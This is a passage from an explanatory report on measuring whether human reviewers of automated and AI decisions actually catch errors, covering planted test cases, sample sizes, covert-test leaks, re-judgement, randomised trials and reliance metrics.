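TIP at the European airport also had no usable equivalent of a false override rate. The system counted the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. Some systems avoid this problem by showing complete prerecorded images of bags, including harmless ones, but they work only where screeners can't see the actual bag.

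### Planting errors in a system's output

The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study did not flag explosives automatically, so the scores measure whether people notice rare threats, but not whether a wrong recommendation misleads them. A test of automation bias has to include a recommendation. An employment office could take an old case with a known answer, change the names and attach the wrong profile. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and introducing a single known error. The office would then put the case in the normal queue, record what the reviewer did and remove the case before anyone acted on it. It would also need cases with correct outputs, including some that look wrong at first, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

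*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) shows that this can work with real hospital staff. Over nine months, 14 radiologists read 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without that had been slipped into their normal work. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. They missed 12% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy women, compared with 20% in the clinic, though the difference in false alarms could be chance. A test session full of errors can therefore make reviewers look much better at catching them than they are in ordinary work.

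The study also shows how to protect staff and patients. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were fake, and none reported recognising one. The researchers invented names and record numbers, kept the cases out of official results and told a radiologist that a case was fake only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. An ethics board approved the plan. The main drawbacks were the work of preparing the cases and the time radiologists spent reviewing them. In a benefits office, reviewing fake cases would make real applicants wait longer for a decision.

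### How many errors to plant

Small tests say very little. If a reviewer catches eight of ten natural errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 44% to 97%, so the reviewer could be missing more than half of all errors or almost none. To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin w, an organisation needs about this many errors:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / w²

For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 246 errors. A system with a 1% error rate would have to make about 24,600 decisions to produce that many naturally, and someone would have to find them all. Planting errors is quicker. If each reviewer gets one planted error a day among 50 cases, a single reviewer would see 246 in about a working year, and an office of 20 would see that many in under three weeks.

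Measuring the false override rate requires more cases because the rate is usually small. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes around 1,500 correct outputs. These can be ordinary cases, provided someone has confirmed that the system was right.

### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may differ from natural ones, because people can only plant mistakes they have thought of. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers after an AI and missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, and the radiologists had dismissed its correct warnings about the other 13. A hospital that planted only false alarms would not have detected either problem. Copying errors that audits or complaints have uncovered would work better, though this still leaves out errors nobody has noticed.

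A second objection is that people may pay more attention only while the test lasts. Airports want TIP to increase attention, because people miss fewer threats when threats appear more often, and they run it continuously, so there is no untested period in which attention could drop. If an organisation tests for only one month a year, attention may drop in the other eleven. To address this, it can plant errors slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, or compare staff who know an audit is under way with staff who don't. Continuous testing can also show when attention falls. In one study using TIP data, detection began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre.

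Constant testing may lead screeners to expect only fictional threats. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports that an image contains no fictional threat, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe, so they recommend keeping covert tests.

The third problem is that people find out they are being tested. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had both local airport staff and headquarters staff run the same covert tests. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, analysed about 15,600 tests. Checkpoint screeners consistently did better when local staff ran the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. *TSA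 Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover, 2016) describes a similar result when an outside contractor repeated tests at 40 airports.

These leaks may have been careless rather than deliberate, but the TSA was reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. Its headquarters inspectors now tell the airport's security director about a test only just before it starts, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after the first round. An office testing its reviewers could likewise use each planted case only once and have the tests run by someone whose own evaluation doesn't depend on the score.

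### Three methods that use real cases

Planted errors are only one way to measure reviewers. The alternatives below use cases the system has really handled.

| Method | Steps | What it estimates | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind decisions | Have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output, then compare their answers with the system's | How often people disagree with the system when it can't influence them | An extra decision on every sampled case |
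| Expert re-judgement | Have experts decide random samples of overrides and acceptances again, without knowing who decided what | Catch rate and false override rate on natural errors | Expert time; experts also make mistakes |
| Random assignment | Send a random share of cases to a reviewer and let the system decide the rest | Net effect of review on errors or harm | Some people get no review |

Having staff decide cases without seeing the system's answer helps measure how much that answer influences them. If they disagree with the system in 12% of cases when they can't see its answer, but override it in only 2% when they can, seeing the answer removes most of the disagreement. This could mean that the system corrects their mistakes or that they defer to it too readily. Evaluators need to know the correct answers to tell which.

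Experts can supply those answers by re-judging decisions, but they have to check acceptances as well as overrides. In a hypothetical office, reviewers override 400 of 10,000 decisions, and experts check 200 of the overrides and 200 of the acceptances. Of the overrides they check, 150 corrected an error and 50 replaced a correct output with a wrong one. Four of the accepted outputs they check were wrong. Scaled up to all 10,000 decisions, this gives 300 corrected errors, 100 wrong overrides and 192 missed errors. The catch rate is then 300 out of 492, or 61%, and the false override rate is about 1%.

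The 61% catch rate is very uncertain because it depends on only four missed errors. The true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be from 0.55% to 5%, which puts the catch rate between 38% and 85%. Checking 2,000 acceptances and finding 40 errors would narrow that range to roughly 54% to 69%. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking acceptances.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies. For random samples of AI-generated work, a company would log what kind of human review each item had, any defects found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. The log would be a useful record of the defects that review misses, but it would not show which kind of review works best, because people tend to review riskier work more closely.

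Random assignment avoids that problem and is the most direct way to test whether review helps. If review cuts errors from 5% to 2.95%, as reviewer A did in the simple model, a trial needs about 1,400 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a cut from 1% to 0.7% with the same probability takes nearly 15,000 cases per group. Someone also has to establish the right answers or follow up on what happened to the people affected by the decisions.

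Leaving some cases without review may also be unlawful or unfair. Burges Salmon reports that under the UK's draft guidance, meaningful involvement requires an assessment of every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The unreviewed cases would therefore need the safeguards for solely automated decisions. A trial that leaves cases unreviewed is easiest to defend where mistakes are minor and reversible and nobody knows whether review helps. Where every case must have a reviewer, an organisation could instead randomly assign some cases to a second, more thorough review, although this would test only the extra review and not the basic one.

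### When a count becomes a target

Organisations may prefer measures that are easier to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective. In May, the EDPS (2026) published a checklist that calls for more formal oversight of riskier decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist includes questions about logs, key performance indicators and the causes of failures. An organisation that picks the override rate as its indicator gives staff a reason to change that rate.

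A minimum override rate encourages reviewers to object on weaker evidence or make harmless changes. A maximum discourages useful corrections, much as comparing miles per disengagement can discourage safety drivers from taking over. Reviewers can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving a file open while they do something else.

A quota for the number of reviews would probably make people more likely to choose easy cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Most began by trying to regrade everything, which they found inefficient. Some groups then favoured answers that were easy or fun to check, even though they had no quota to meet.

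Judging oversight by review time can also penalise better tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager would have concluded that oversight had got worse if they took long reviews as a sign of care, or that it had improved if they surveyed staff confidence.

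Catch rates from planted errors are harder to manipulate because reviewers don't know which cases are tests, but they still need to be paired with false override rates. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information only as an option, although this would reveal more than the logs about whether reviewers notice mistakes.

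### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the system's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Two published measures of this require people to answer both before and after seeing the system's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person switched to the system's answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share where the person kept their own answer, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong.

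Someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so neither number is useful alone. In a similar pair of results, Berger and colleagues found that people resisted most wrong advice but also most right advice, which suggests that underuse was the larger problem in those tasks.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the system start with the same wrong answer. In the breast screening study, 32 of the 45 missed cancers were missed by both the AI and the radiologist, so a hospital could improve its reliance scores without finding any of those 32. Asking for a first answer may also change how people work. An organisation that doesn't normally ask for one would be measuring a different process from the one it uses.

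### Engagement counts as warning signs

Ordinary counts can still help in deciding where to look. They take almost no effort to collect, and an unusual value is a good reason to run one of the more laborious tests.

| Warning sign | Possible harmless reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The system is very accurate | Re-judge a random sample of acceptances; plant errors; see how much extra work an override takes |
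| Reviews too short to read the file | Simple cases, or a better interface | Time a careful review; compare review times for approvals and rejections; look at workloads |
| A sudden rise in overrides | A new type of case, or newly trained staff | Test the software for a fault; read the recorded reasons |
| A sudden fall in overrides | A better version of the system | Compare the error rate before and after; look for new targets, staff cuts or a changed screen |

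Breaking the numbers down makes them more useful, because an average review time can hide how quickly managers reject low-scoring candidates, as in the ICO's example of rejection with a click. A sudden rise in overrides deserves particular attention because reviewers may correct a failing system case by case without realising that it has failed, as in the heart-sound trial.
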